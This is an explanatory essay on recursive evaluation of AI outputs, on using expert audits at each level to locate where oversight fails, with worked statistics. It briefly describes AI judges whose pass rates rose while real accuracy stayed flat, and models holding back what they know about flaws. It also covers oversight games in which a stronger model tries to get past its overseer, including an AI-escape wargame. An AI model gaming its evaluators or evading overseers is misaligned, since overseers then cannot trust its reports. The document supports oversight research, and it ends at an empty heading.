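# Finding the level at which recursive evaluation starts to fail, from expert audits

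## Recursive evaluation and the role of expert audits

Recursive evaluation is a way of judging AI outputs that are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. The person gets help from an AI assistant that people trained on easier judgments, some of which they made with the help of a simpler assistant. Each layer of judgments therefore depends on the layers below it. Errors in one layer may spread to the layers above, and the people at the top will have trouble noticing because they rely on the help that has failed. One remedy is to have qualified experts rejudge a sample of items at every layer and count how often they disagree with the original judgments. The statistical problem is to infer from those counts at which layer the evaluation starts to fail and when the failure began.

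### Recursive reward modelling

The best-known design of this kind is recursive reward modelling. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as a research direction, without guaranteeing that it would succeed. It builds on ordinary reward modelling. A person gives feedback on an AI agent's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns from that feedback what the person wants, and the agent then trains by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model. This works as long as the person can tell good outcomes from bad ones, which most people can't do when the outcome is a folded protein, a corporate network or a page of machine code.

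In step 1, the person trains an agent A₁ without help. In each later step k, the agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the person evaluate outcomes while the person trains Aₖ. Aₖ₋₁ might summarize a large body of data, provide background information, or solve a sub-problem that the person has split off. Its job is narrower than that of Aₖ, because it only helps the person assess the task and does not perform it.

Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Feedback is slow because somebody has to read a whole novel to give it. An assistant could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and each of these tasks is simple enough for people to train an assistant on directly. In their other example, the agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and the assistant reviews whether the experiments were sound and the text reflects the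 results. As the recursion level k grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and trusts assistants with the rest.

### The assumption that evaluating is easier than producing

The scheme depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues noted an exception when the output is a bare yes or no, since judging it can be as hard as answering the question. They suggested asking for an explanation too, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. The exception matters in a stack because many of the judgments in it are yes-or-no verdicts. If an assistant reports only that "this section is sound", the person has little to evaluate.

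Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, write that evaluating a model's assistance must be simpler than evaluating the original task, as confirming a bug is simpler than finding one. They trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people with access to those critiques found about 50% more flaws. But the models' critiques showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, so even large models may have relevant knowledge about flaws that they don't pass on to the people they assist.

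Newer evidence supports a narrow form of the assumption. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had a deliberately weak model judge solutions to research-level mathematics problems. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of valid from invalid. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether one named error was real and serious. The gap is large, but something still has to propose the right error first. Both experiments concern a single step of assistance, and neither tests what happens when the assistant's own training rested on assisted judgments.

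### How a level can fail when the one below works

Even if the assistant at some step makes no mistakes, the judgment above it can still be wrong. Leike and colleagues pointed out that the sub-questions in an evaluation must cover every aspect of the outcome, because the new agent may push any uncovered aspect in any direction. The person also has to combine the answers. Every paragraph in a section may be accurate while the section contradicts itself, and no verdict on a single paragraph would reveal the contradiction. A *local error* is a mistake of this sort, made at a level whose inputs were sound. An *inherited error* comes from a mistake that a lower level passed up.

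Leike and colleagues left open whether inherited errors grow at higher levels. Small mistakes in Aₖ₋₁ might cause larger ones in Aₖ, or the training might dampen them, for instance through ensembles of agents or agents that look for each other's mistakes. If the accumulated error stays within bounds, they argued, one could make the case for the whole hierarchy much like a proof by induction. But an induction needs its step to hold for every k, and in practice good results at the lowest levels are evidence only about those levels.

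*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* makes the corresponding point about automated decision pipelines.

According to that 2026 paper, measuring how gaps in the evidence compound requires outside ground truth at each stage. Without it, nobody can tell whether a gap came from an earlier stage or arose at the current one.

### A running example with five levels

In a hypothetical case, an AI system writes research reports of a few hundred pages. To check whether each report is sound, its overseers split the work as follows.

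| Level | Depth from the root | Question for the judge | Help from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Does the cited source support this sentence? | None |
| 1 | 3 | Is this paragraph accurate and well argued? | Checks of its sentences |
| 2 | 2 | Does this section establish what it claims? | Assessments of its paragraphs |
| 3 | 1 | Is this chapter sound and complete? | Assessments of its sections |
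| 4 | 0 | Is the whole report sound? | Assessments of its chapters |

The *level* of a judgment is the number of layers beneath it whose results reach the judge through an AI assistant. At level 0, a person reads a sentence and its source and judges the sentence without an assistant. An assistant trained on those judgments then checks the sentences of a paragraph for the person who judges the paragraph at level 1. Higher levels follow the same pattern.

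Some papers count depth from the top of the tree instead. If the root has depth 0 and all branches are equally long, an item's level is the root's level minus the item's depth. With the root at level 4, a chapter at depth 1 is at level 4 − 1 = 3. If a paper gives the root depth 1, the level is one higher than this subtraction gives. The subtraction fails in an uneven tree, such as one where a short chapter has no sections, and one has to count up from the sentences along the longest chain. The next section discusses an experiment on recursive summaries of books, which have the same tree shape.

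An *assisted judgment* is a verdict that a person, or a model trained on such verdicts, reaches with the help of AI outputs from lower levels. An *expert audit* is an independent, more careful judgment of a sampled item by a qualified person, which the overseers compare with the assisted one. Experts also audit the unassisted verdicts at level 0. The *disagreement rate* of a level is the share of its audited items on which the two verdicts differ. It only approximates the error rate because experts make mistakes too.

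The expert has to answer the same question as the original judge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a case study of how researchers validate automatic scoring of long answers, recommends human annotation that mirrors the instructions the AI evaluator received. It also found that the interpretation of agreement figures depends on the annotators' expertise. For a judge meant to represent general users, near-experts may be a better reference than deep specialists. But the overseers in the example care whether a report is right, so they need people who know its subject.

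Recursive evaluations also need people who check evidence from outside the stack of judges. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that a hierarchy of AI judges with no outside anchor can become self-consistent while diverging from human judgment, for instance by amplifying a preference for fluency over accuracy. A lemma in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) gives one reason. If each judge sees only what the layer below passes up, its information is a function of what that layer saw, so no later judge has finer information than an earlier one. This condition is strict, and it no longer holds if a chapter judge opens the sources herself, as an expert auditor should.

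### Two questions, and why pooled agreement is no help

To find the level at which judgments become unacceptable, the overseers compare each level's error rate with a *tolerance*, the highest rate they are willing to accept there, which they fix in advance. To find when a given level became worse, they compare its error rate with its own past rates. The two comparisons can give opposite results for the same level. Chapter judgments, at level 3, may have been poor from the first day and never changed, in which case the overseers should stop relying on level 3 and everything above it until they have redesigned the task. Paragraph judgments may have slipped from 1% errors to 2% last month and still be well within a tolerance of 5%, in which case the overseers should find out what changed.

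A single agreement figure for all the audits can hide failures at the higher levels, because most judgments are made at the lower ones. Take a report with 4 chapters, each with 5 sections of 6 paragraphs, and 5 sentences in each paragraph. That makes 600 judgments at level 0, 120 at level 1, 20 at level 2, 4 at level 3 and 1 at level 4. Suppose, for illustration, that experts would disagree with 2% of the sentence verdicts, 3% of the paragraph verdicts and 30% of the verdicts at higher levels. The expected disagreement across all 745 judgments is 3.1%, so the overseers would see about 97% agreement despite the 30% disagreement at the upper three levels.

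If experts audit equal numbers of judgments at each level instead, the same system shows 19% disagreement. The pooled figure therefore depends on how they sample, and neither number shows that evaluation starts to fail at level 2. The pooled figure is also poor at showing when something changed. If disagreement on chapters doubled to 60%, the figure weighted by the number of judgments would rise only from 3.1% to 3.3%. It would also fall if the reports had more sentences per paragraph, even if judgments were no better at any level.

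*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same dilution in an experiment on monitoring AI products. Li lowered quality slightly on one topic, on a criterion where the cheap AI judge could not detect the change. A test that pooled the topics never detected it, whether a stronger judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it at the same percentages. The experiment did not test levels of recursion, but I expect the same result there because the dilution comes from averaging.

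### Success as the number of oversight steps grows

The most detailed numbers on stacked oversight come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They studied what they call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Each step is a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a stronger opponent, the Houdini, who tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

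$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two players' ratings at that particular game. Oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins every step, so the overall probability is the product of the step probabilities. With five steps at 95% each, it comes to 77%.

More steps are not simply worse, however, because each of them spans a smaller gap in ability. Where skill at the game rises one for one with general ability on both sides, Engels and colleagues derive

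$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

for $n$ steps. Here $\Delta_g$ is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and $\Delta_d$ is the gap between them in skill at the game. Put in $\Delta_g = 800$ and $\Delta_d = 0$, a game that favours the Guard between players of equal general ability. One step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 83% and five steps 88%, but twenty steps only 78%. With $\Delta_g = 400$ and $\Delta_d = 800$ the game favours the Houdini, and a second step cuts success from about 1% to about 0.1%. In such games a single step appears to be best.

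"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fitted Elo ratings to matches between language models in four games, then chose the number of oversight steps that maximised success. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame about an AI trying to escape. The rates fall further against stronger systems. The debate figure makes the method look better than it is, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

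Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the multi-step figures from them. They acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could compound errors or reduce them. Their steps also separate models of increasing ability, whereas the levels in the running example separate pieces of text of increasing scope. In both cases, though, the final success rate is a product, so one low factor can make it low, and the final rate alone doesn't show which factor was responsible.

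### The state of direct evidence

A search of arXiv and the wider web in autumn 2026 found no study that combines expert audits at each level of a recursive evaluation with a formal test of where or when it fails. The statistical methods for doing so come mostly from quality control, medicine and sequential analysis, and the argument for using them here is that the problems have a similar structure.

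Li again provides the nearest formal test. He had an AI judge score a fixed set of human-labelled items at intervals and tracked the gap between scores and labels with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that can be inspected after every observation without raising the false-alarm probability. It detected a silent change of the judge's version in all 60 runs, but the test had only one level of judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) likewise supports inference that stays valid as human audits of AI labels arrive. In its experiments, inference remained valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items, because validity depends on choosing audit items at random, not on the judges' accuracy.

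Studies of recursive judges have measured performance layer by layer. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on scores from a copy of itself that checked its reasoning, and compared both roles with human-verified labels on 100 prompts. Late in training, the judge's accuracy on hard items was still rising while the checker's scores grew less faithful, so monitoring the judge alone would have missed the decline. They combined the two measures into one index, with bootstrap intervals, to decide when to stop training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, report human accuracy at successive orders of critique.

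In the related field of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to improve themselves, researchers also check the process less often than the product. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, coded 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select it, and 22% audited two or more reruns of the full loop.

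## Measuring disagreement at each level

To audit a judgment, the overseers pick an item at random from those judged at a level, decide what material the expert may consult, record her verdict before she learns the assisted one, and compare the two. Any of these choices can change the disagreement rate even when the assisted judgments stay the same.

### One audit, step by step

To sample paragraph verdicts at level 1 of the running example, the overseers list every paragraph verdict from the reports in question and use a random number generator to pick from the list. If somebody has already removed the paragraphs that looked awkward to judge, the disagreement rate will apply only to the easy ones.

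They then write down what the expert may see and keep to it for every item at that level. The expert answers the same question as the original judge and records her verdict before seeing the assisted one, because otherwise she may defer to it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, stresses how hard it is to give useful help to judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually right. An auditor who knows that nine in ten assisted verdicts are correct is in the same position, and when she defers, she lowers the measured disagreement rate. To measure this effect, overseers could borrow the design of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which five annotators labelled each of 200 quotes without help and others labelled them after seeing a language model's suggestions in one of three formats.

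Another AI judge is a poor substitute for the expert. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a self-play study in which an AI judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy on a hidden exact-match test stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges accepted many of the same errors, so an audit by those judges would have missed much of the problem.

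Comparing two yes-or-no verdicts is easy unless the expert can't decide. The overseers need a rule for undecided items before the first audit. If they drop these items, they will probably drop more at the higher levels, where the questions are harder, and those levels will look better than they are.

### What the expert may see

Suppose a source reports that a drug reduced relapses by a tenth, but a paragraph says it halved them, and the assistant tells the section judge that the paragraph is accurate. The section concludes that the drug works very well. The judge approves the section because this conclusion follows from the paragraph.

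An expert who takes the paragraph assessments as given will approve it too, and the overseers will record an agreement, but an expert who opens the source will reject it. The first expert is measuring only local error, meaning mistakes the judge made in handling its inputs. The second is measuring local and inherited error together, or *total error*. Two teams could therefore audit the same section verdicts, report 5% and 12% disagreement, and both be right.

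A high local error rate means that the task at that level needs work. A high total rate with a low local rate suggests that the problem lies in the levels below. Only the total rate bears on whether overseers can rely on the verdict, but measuring it takes much more effort because the expert has to go back to the sources.

A paragraph auditor could also be given the whole report but not its sources. She could then notice that page 40 contradicts page 12, but she would still miss the misreported drug trial. Similarly, when Nie and colleagues had a model search one part of a mathematical solution for errors, they always gave it the complete solution as well.

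### The book-summarization experiment

The best historical case is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarized each chunk, then repeatedly summarized the summaries until one remained. It learned from example summaries written by people and from people's choices of the better summary in pairs the model had written. For tasks above the chunk level, an existing model first wrote the summaries used as input.

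Wu and colleagues called a task's distance from the bottom its height, which is the same count as its level. The appendices give the dimensions of a typical tree, in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

| Height | Input to the task | Longest summary allowed | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
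| 2 | Usually 2 to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | A few |
| 3 | Usually 2 to 8 summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The labelers measured local error, because at every height they judged a summary only against its direct input. At height 2, that input was a page or two of model-written summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated any plot errors in them deserved a good rating.

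Even at height 0, where the input is the book's own text, a short passage can be misleading. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeler who has only the same passage cannot catch this error.

Wu and colleagues also ran an evaluation that came close to measuring total error. For each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, two labelers each read the book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. Over 15% of the best large model's summaries scored 5 and over 5% scored 6, but its summaries were on average far worse than the human ones. The full-book ratings were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate subtasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one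 level to the next.

That is probably much of the explanation, but other differences between the ratings may also matter. The full-book raters had read the book, so they could also notice missing context, and they may have applied a stricter standard to a summary of a whole novel. Rating the same summary twice, once against its input and once against the book, would isolate inherited error. The paper also has no table of ratings by height, so readers can't tell where in the tree most of the quality was lost.

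Before the full-book evaluation began, Wu and colleagues had already noticed from the subtask ratings that the last large model in the project was worse than its predecessor. They also found that labelers agreed with each other less when they judged the input summaries less coherent. Since the inputs got worse higher in the tree, the ratings there were probably noisier.

The researchers considered letting labelers consult the original text when the inputs were confusing or contradictory, and thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They decided against it because their models could handle only short inputs and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work. Labelers' time also matters for audits. A labeler took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write the summary, more than 50 times as long as a single subtask.

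In the later paper *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) used Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which accept much longer inputs, and supplied passages from the original document whenever the model merged summaries. In a hand check of one novel, 59.1% of the claims in the ordinary merged summary were correct. This rose to 72.7% when the model received source passages alongside the intermediate summaries, but fell to 48.8% when passages replaced the summaries. The check may have been too small to establish the improvement, since 59.1% could mean as few as 13 correct claims out of 22. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions across many documents, nevertheless adopted the approach of replacing summaries with source passages for its own merging.

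Ou and Lapata's automatic scores again depend heavily on the reference. When the larger model summarized novels, replacing summaries with cited passages raised a score for consistency with the source text from 57.8 to 78.4, but lowered a score for agreement with the facts in an expert-written plot summary from 42.2 to 21.8. The new summaries matched the book better line by line but left out more of the story. *BooookScore* (2023) found that omissions were the most common type of error in book summaries by language models. An auditor who sees only the intermediate summaries will often miss an omission, because nothing she reads refers to the missing event.

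### How errors accumulate when every level is equally good

A rising total error rate doesn't prove that the higher levels are worse. Suppose that judges at every level make a local error 5% of the time, and that an error in the level below carries over into the verdict above 80% of the time. Write $\ell$ for the local error rate, $s$ for the share of lower errors that are passed up and $T_k$ for total error at level $k$. Then

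$$T_0 = \ell, \qquad T_k = \ell + (1-\ell)\,s\,T_{k-1}.$$

At level 1 the total error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 8.8%. Across the five levels it is 5.0, 8.8, 11.7, 13.9 and 15.6%, and with more levels it would approach 20.8%. If overseers tolerate 10%, levels 0 and 1 pass and level 2 fails. They might then redesign the section task, although an audit of local error would show 5% at every level, meaning that section judges are exactly as good as sentence judges.

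The result depends heavily on the pass-up share, $s$. With $s$ at 20% instead of 80%, total error levels off at about 6.2%. Direct evidence on the size of $s$ is scarce and mixed. The encouraging evidence comes from *RAPTOR* (2024), a retrieval system that also builds trees of summaries. A check of its summaries found small fabrications, such as a sister whom the text never mentions, but they did not spread to higher layers. That would put $s$ near zero for errors of that kind.

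The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests a much higher pass-up share. An AI critic read two earlier answers to a question and then gave its own. With the model Qwen2.5 14B, the critic was right 98.4% of the time after two right answers and 1.1% after two wrong ones, so its local error rate was 1.6% and its pass-up share was 98.9%. The weaker Gemma2 9B had a local error rate of 35.7% and a pass-up share of 86.4%. At the third order of critique, its local error rate fell to 7.2%, but its pass-up share rose to 97.3%.

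These figures probably overstate the effect of bad inputs. Wen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in fewer than 70% of its attempts, and a model that gets a question wrong twice may be unable to answer it even with good inputs. Correcting the inputs and rerunning the judgment would show whether the bad inputs caused the error.

People did better in the same study. On a set of 64 school mathematics questions, human accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive orders of critique, though the rise from 91% to 94% is a difference of only two questions. The critics could see the original question at every stage, so they never had to rely solely on what the previous stage passed on.

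The formula assumes that each judgment rests on a single lower one, but a paragraph verdict in the example rests on five sentence checks. If each check is wrong 5% of the time independently and each error passes up with probability 80%, the paragraph verdict is wrong 22.5% of the time, rather than the 8.8% the formula gives. One bad sentence often won't change the verdict on a paragraph, so the share of errors that pass up from each sentence should be below 80%. The formula also ignores local mistakes that cancel an inherited one.

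### The estimator and its interval

If experts disagree with $d_k$ of the $n_k$ items they audit at level $k$, the estimated disagreement rate is $\hat p_k = d_k/n_k$. The Wald interval, which most textbooks give first, is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, but it is unreliable when disagreements are rare. After 20 audits without a disagreement, it runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 audits can't show that the true rate is zero.

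Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers the Wald interval unrealistic for small custom test sets. Based on simulations, he also warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, when there are fewer than 100 items. If all 20 of 20 audited items are agreements, the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does, because every resample also contains 20 agreements. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

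The interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 behaves better. It contains every rate that a standard test would not reject given the data:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 20 audits without a disagreement it runs from 0% to 16%, which is a fair description of how little the overseers know.

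In the running example, the overseers collect 200 reports and draw one item at random per level from each, which gives 200 audits per level. They take only one item per level from each report because the Wilson formula assumes the items are independent, and chapters of the same report tend to be right or wrong together because they share a subject and an AI author. The experts work from the original sources, so their audits measure total error. The experts disagree with the assisted verdicts as follows:

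| Level | Item | Disagreements in 200 audits | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sentence | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 1 | Paragraph | 22 | 11% | 7.4% to 16.1% |
| 2 | Section | 24 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| 3 | Chapter | 42 | 21% | 15.9% to 27.2% |
| 4 | Whole report | 50 | 25% | 19.5% to 31.4% |

Even with 200 audits, each interval is between 8 and 12 points wide. The intervals for levels 2 and 3 overlap slightly, but determining whether the two rates differ requires a test that compares the levels directly. The disagreement rates are also not yet error rates, because some of the disagreements will be the experts' own mistakes.

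The pattern still suggests that something changes at level 3, although the jump there could be due to chance. If every level had the same local error rate and pass-up share, each rise in total error would be smaller than the one before. Here the rate rises by one, one, nine and four points.

### Items with unequal chances of selection

Overseers often have good reason to audit doubtful items more heavily. They must then weight each audited item by the inverse of its chance of selection, $w_i = 1/\pi_i$, and compute

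$$\hat p_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $d_i$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Say that the assistant flags 20% of paragraphs as doubtful, and the overseers audit 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. Experts disagree on 20 of the flagged paragraphs and 4 of the others. The raw rate is 24 in 200, or 12%. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%, which is what a simple random sample would give on average.

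The Wilson formula gives the interval, with $\hat p(1-\hat p)/\hat V$ in place of $n$. Here $\hat V = \sum_h W_h^2\,\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)/n_h$ is the estimated variance of the weighted rate, and $W_h$ is each group's share of all paragraphs. In this case the replacement for $n$ is 216, so the 200 audits are about as precise as 216 random ones, and the interval runs from about 4% to 11%. The approximation fails if no group has any disagreements, since the estimated variance is then zero.

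Tasks can also end up with unequal chances of being picked by accident. For much of their training data, Wu and colleagues picked a random depth in the tree and then a random task at that depth. This is a sensible way to avoid drawing nearly every task from the bottom level, but in an uneven tree, tasks at the same level can be at different depths. If one depth has 10 tasks and another has 60, a task at the first is six times as likely to be picked as a task at the second, and should get a sixth of the weight.

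### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work

The disagreement rate counts two kinds of mistake as one. Suppose that the assisted judges at level 3 accepted 150 of the 200 chapters and rejected 50, and that the 42 disagreements break down like this:

| | Expert: sound | Expert: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted judge accepted | 114 | 36 |
| Assisted judge rejected | 6 | 44 |

The judges wrongly rejected 6 of 120 sound chapters (5%, with an interval from 2.3% to 10.5%) and wrongly accepted 36 of 80 unsound ones (45%, with an interval from 34.6% to 55.9%). The overall disagreement rate of 21% combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often the judges accepted unsound chapters.

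Which rate matters more depends on the use. Nie and colleagues were looking for rare valid solutions to research problems, so they capped the rate of wrongly rejected work and then rejected as much invalid work as they could. They point out that when valid work is rare, a judge who rejects everything has high accuracy. They also derived the review cost. If a share $p$ of candidates is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one that survives is

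$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}$$

where TNR is the share of invalid work that the judge rejects and FNR the share of valid work that it rejects. With 5% valid candidates and an FNR of 5%, a judge that rejects 90% of invalid work leaves experts 3 candidates to read per valid one. At 60% they have to read 9. The overseers in the running example have the opposite priority, since they would sooner recheck a good chapter than rely on a bad one.

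Experts have to audit rejected work as well as accepted work to get both rates. If they audit only accepted chapters, they can learn that 36 of 150 (24%) are unsound, but not how many unsound chapters the judges caught.

### Graded and pairwise judgments

When judges give grades, the overseers have to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement, and it helps to report more than one measure. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), a study of how to recommend software skills to AI agents, had two annotators grade 300 items for relevance on a three-level scale without seeing each other's grades or any model's. They gave the same grade to 97.7% of the items and were never more than one level apart. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.965, and a version that penalizes larger differences more was 0.973. Exact agreement between the human and AI grades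 was clearly lower, but the grades were within one level 93 to 99% of the time.

None of these measures gives the direction of the differences. A judge who grades everything one level too high would score 100% on agreement within one level, so the overseers should also report the average signed difference. Even when agreement is high, it isn't safe to run tests on the judges' grades alone. Arawjo found that for many numeric agreement measures, the risk of a false positive is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect". He proposes estimating the judge's bias from a small set of human labels and correcting for it.

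For pairwise judgments, the expert sees two outputs in random order and picks the better one, and the overseers count how often her choice differs from the evaluator's. Someone who guesses will disagree half the time, so a rate of 25% is halfway between full agreement and guessing. But many pairs are close in quality. Wu and colleagues' labelers had read the same books in full and still ranked about a fifth of pairs of model summaries differently.

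## Separating expert error from genuine degradation

The experts in the running example disagreed with 12% of the section verdicts and 21% of the chapter verdicts. Some of those disagreements are the experts' own mistakes, and experts probably make more mistakes about a chapter than about a section. The increase may therefore come from worse assisted judgments, more expert mistakes, or both. To find out, the overseers need to know how often the experts are wrong.

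### The basic correction

Suppose that every item has a right answer, yes or no. Assisted judgments are wrong at rate $e$ and experts at rate $h$, and the errors are independent, so an expert is no more likely to err on an item that the assisted judge got wrong. The two verdicts differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The disagreement rate is therefore

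$$D = e(1-h) + h(1-e) = e + h - 2eh,$$

and solving for the error rate of the assisted judgments gives

$$e = \frac{D-h}{1-2h}.$$

With 21% disagreement and experts who err 5% of the time, $e$ is 0.16/0.90, or 17.8%.

The overseers can also adjust the tolerance instead of the disagreement rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for AI judges by converting a tolerable failure rate into a threshold for the judge's error-prone verdicts. In the notation used here, a tolerance $t$ corresponds to a disagreement rate of $h + (1-2h)t$. If the overseers tolerate 10% errors, they should worry above 14% disagreement when $h$ is 5%, and above 22% when $h$ is 15%. The 21% disagreement on the chapter verdicts exceeds the first threshold but not the second.

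### Duplicate audits

In a *duplicate audit*, a second expert judges an item that a colleague has already audited, without seeing the colleague's verdict or the assisted one. If the two are equally good and err independently, they disagree at rate

$$R = 2h(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R}}{2}.$$

The equation has a second solution for $h$ above 50%, which would mean that experts are wrong more often than right. If experts disagree on 19 of 200 duplicate sentence audits, $R$ is 9.5% and $h$ is 5%.

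The second verdict has to come from another person, because a judge who makes the same mistake twice looks perfectly consistent. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran an AI judge twice on 2,160 episodes in which AI agents handled customer requests. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

The difference between the two formulas is $D - R = (e-h)(1-2h)$. So if experts disagree with the assisted verdicts less often than with each other, then under this model the assisted judges make fewer errors than the experts.

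### The running example, corrected twice

Suppose the overseers start with duplicate audits of sentences only, find the 5% error rate above, and apply it at every level. The estimated error is then about 18% at level 3 and 22% at level 4, well above the estimates for lower levels.

They later commission duplicates at the other levels. At levels 1 and 2 the result is again 5%. At levels 3 and 4, second experts rejudge 100 chapters and 100 whole reports, and disagree with the first experts on 51 of the 200, so $R$ is 25.5% and $h$ is 15%.

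| Level | Disagreement | Error if $h$ is 5% everywhere | $h$ from duplicates at that level | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 11% | 6.7% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 12% | 7.8% | 5% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 21% | 17.8% | 15% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 22.2% | 15% | 14.3% |

The apparent failure at level 3 has disappeared. The estimated error rises by less than one percentage point from sections to chapters, and the whole report is now the first level to exceed the 10% tolerance.

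### Uncertainty in the corrected rates

The estimate of $h$ comes from a sample too, and its uncertainty carries over to $e$. To a first approximation, with $m$ duplicate audits,

$$\text{Var}(\hat e) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat D) + (1-2e)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat h)}{(1-2h)^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat h) \approx \frac{R(1-R)}{4m(1-2h)^2}.$$

The 200 duplicates put $h$ between about 11% and 19% for chapters. The 95% interval for $e$ is then 0% to 18% for chapters and 5% to 24% for whole reports. So the audits no longer show that level 3 fails, but they don't show that it meets a 10% tolerance either. Each extra percentage point of expert error lowers the estimate of $e$ for chapters by about 1.2 points.

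The formula treats $\hat D$ and $\hat h$ as independent, although both depend on the first expert's verdicts. When she makes more mistakes than usual, both go up, and part of the effect cancels. Accounting for this would make the intervals here slightly narrower. A bootstrap that resamples whole items, with all their verdicts, does so automatically.

Expert errors increase the number of audits needed, even when the overseers know the experts' error rate exactly. With $h$ at 15%, the denominator alone doubles the variance, so the overseers need about twice as many audits as they would calculate from the disagreement rate by itself.

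### Why disagreement alone cannot divide the blame

The formula for $D$ is symmetric in $e$ and $h$, so disagreement is 21% whether assisted judges err 17.8% of the time and experts 5%, or the reverse. More audits of the same kind would make the 21% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which group makes more errors.

This ambiguity is awkward in a recursive evaluation because the higher levels are harder for experts as well as assisted judges. Suppose the assisted judges err 7.8% of the time on both sections and chapters. A rise in expert error from 5% to 15.7% would then account for the entire rise in disagreement from 12% to 21%.

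Difficulty also varies within a level, which breaks the independence assumption. If half the chapters are so easy that nobody errs on them, and judges and experts each err 30% of the time on the other half, the true error rate is 15% for both groups. But both disagreement rates are 21%, and the formulas then give estimates of 11.9% for $e$ and for $h$. These estimates are too low because the errors cluster on the same chapters, where two wrong verdicts often agree.

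One response is to sort the items by difficulty and make the correction within each group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did something similar with AI judges. It sorted 1,000 items into three groups by how much human labels varied, estimated each judge's error rates within each group, and calculated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges erred independently. If the actual vote is less accurate than that, the judges' errors are dependent in a way the three groups don't explain. Overseers could group chapters by subject or length, though they would need enough duplicates in every group.

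### When one kind of mistake is more common

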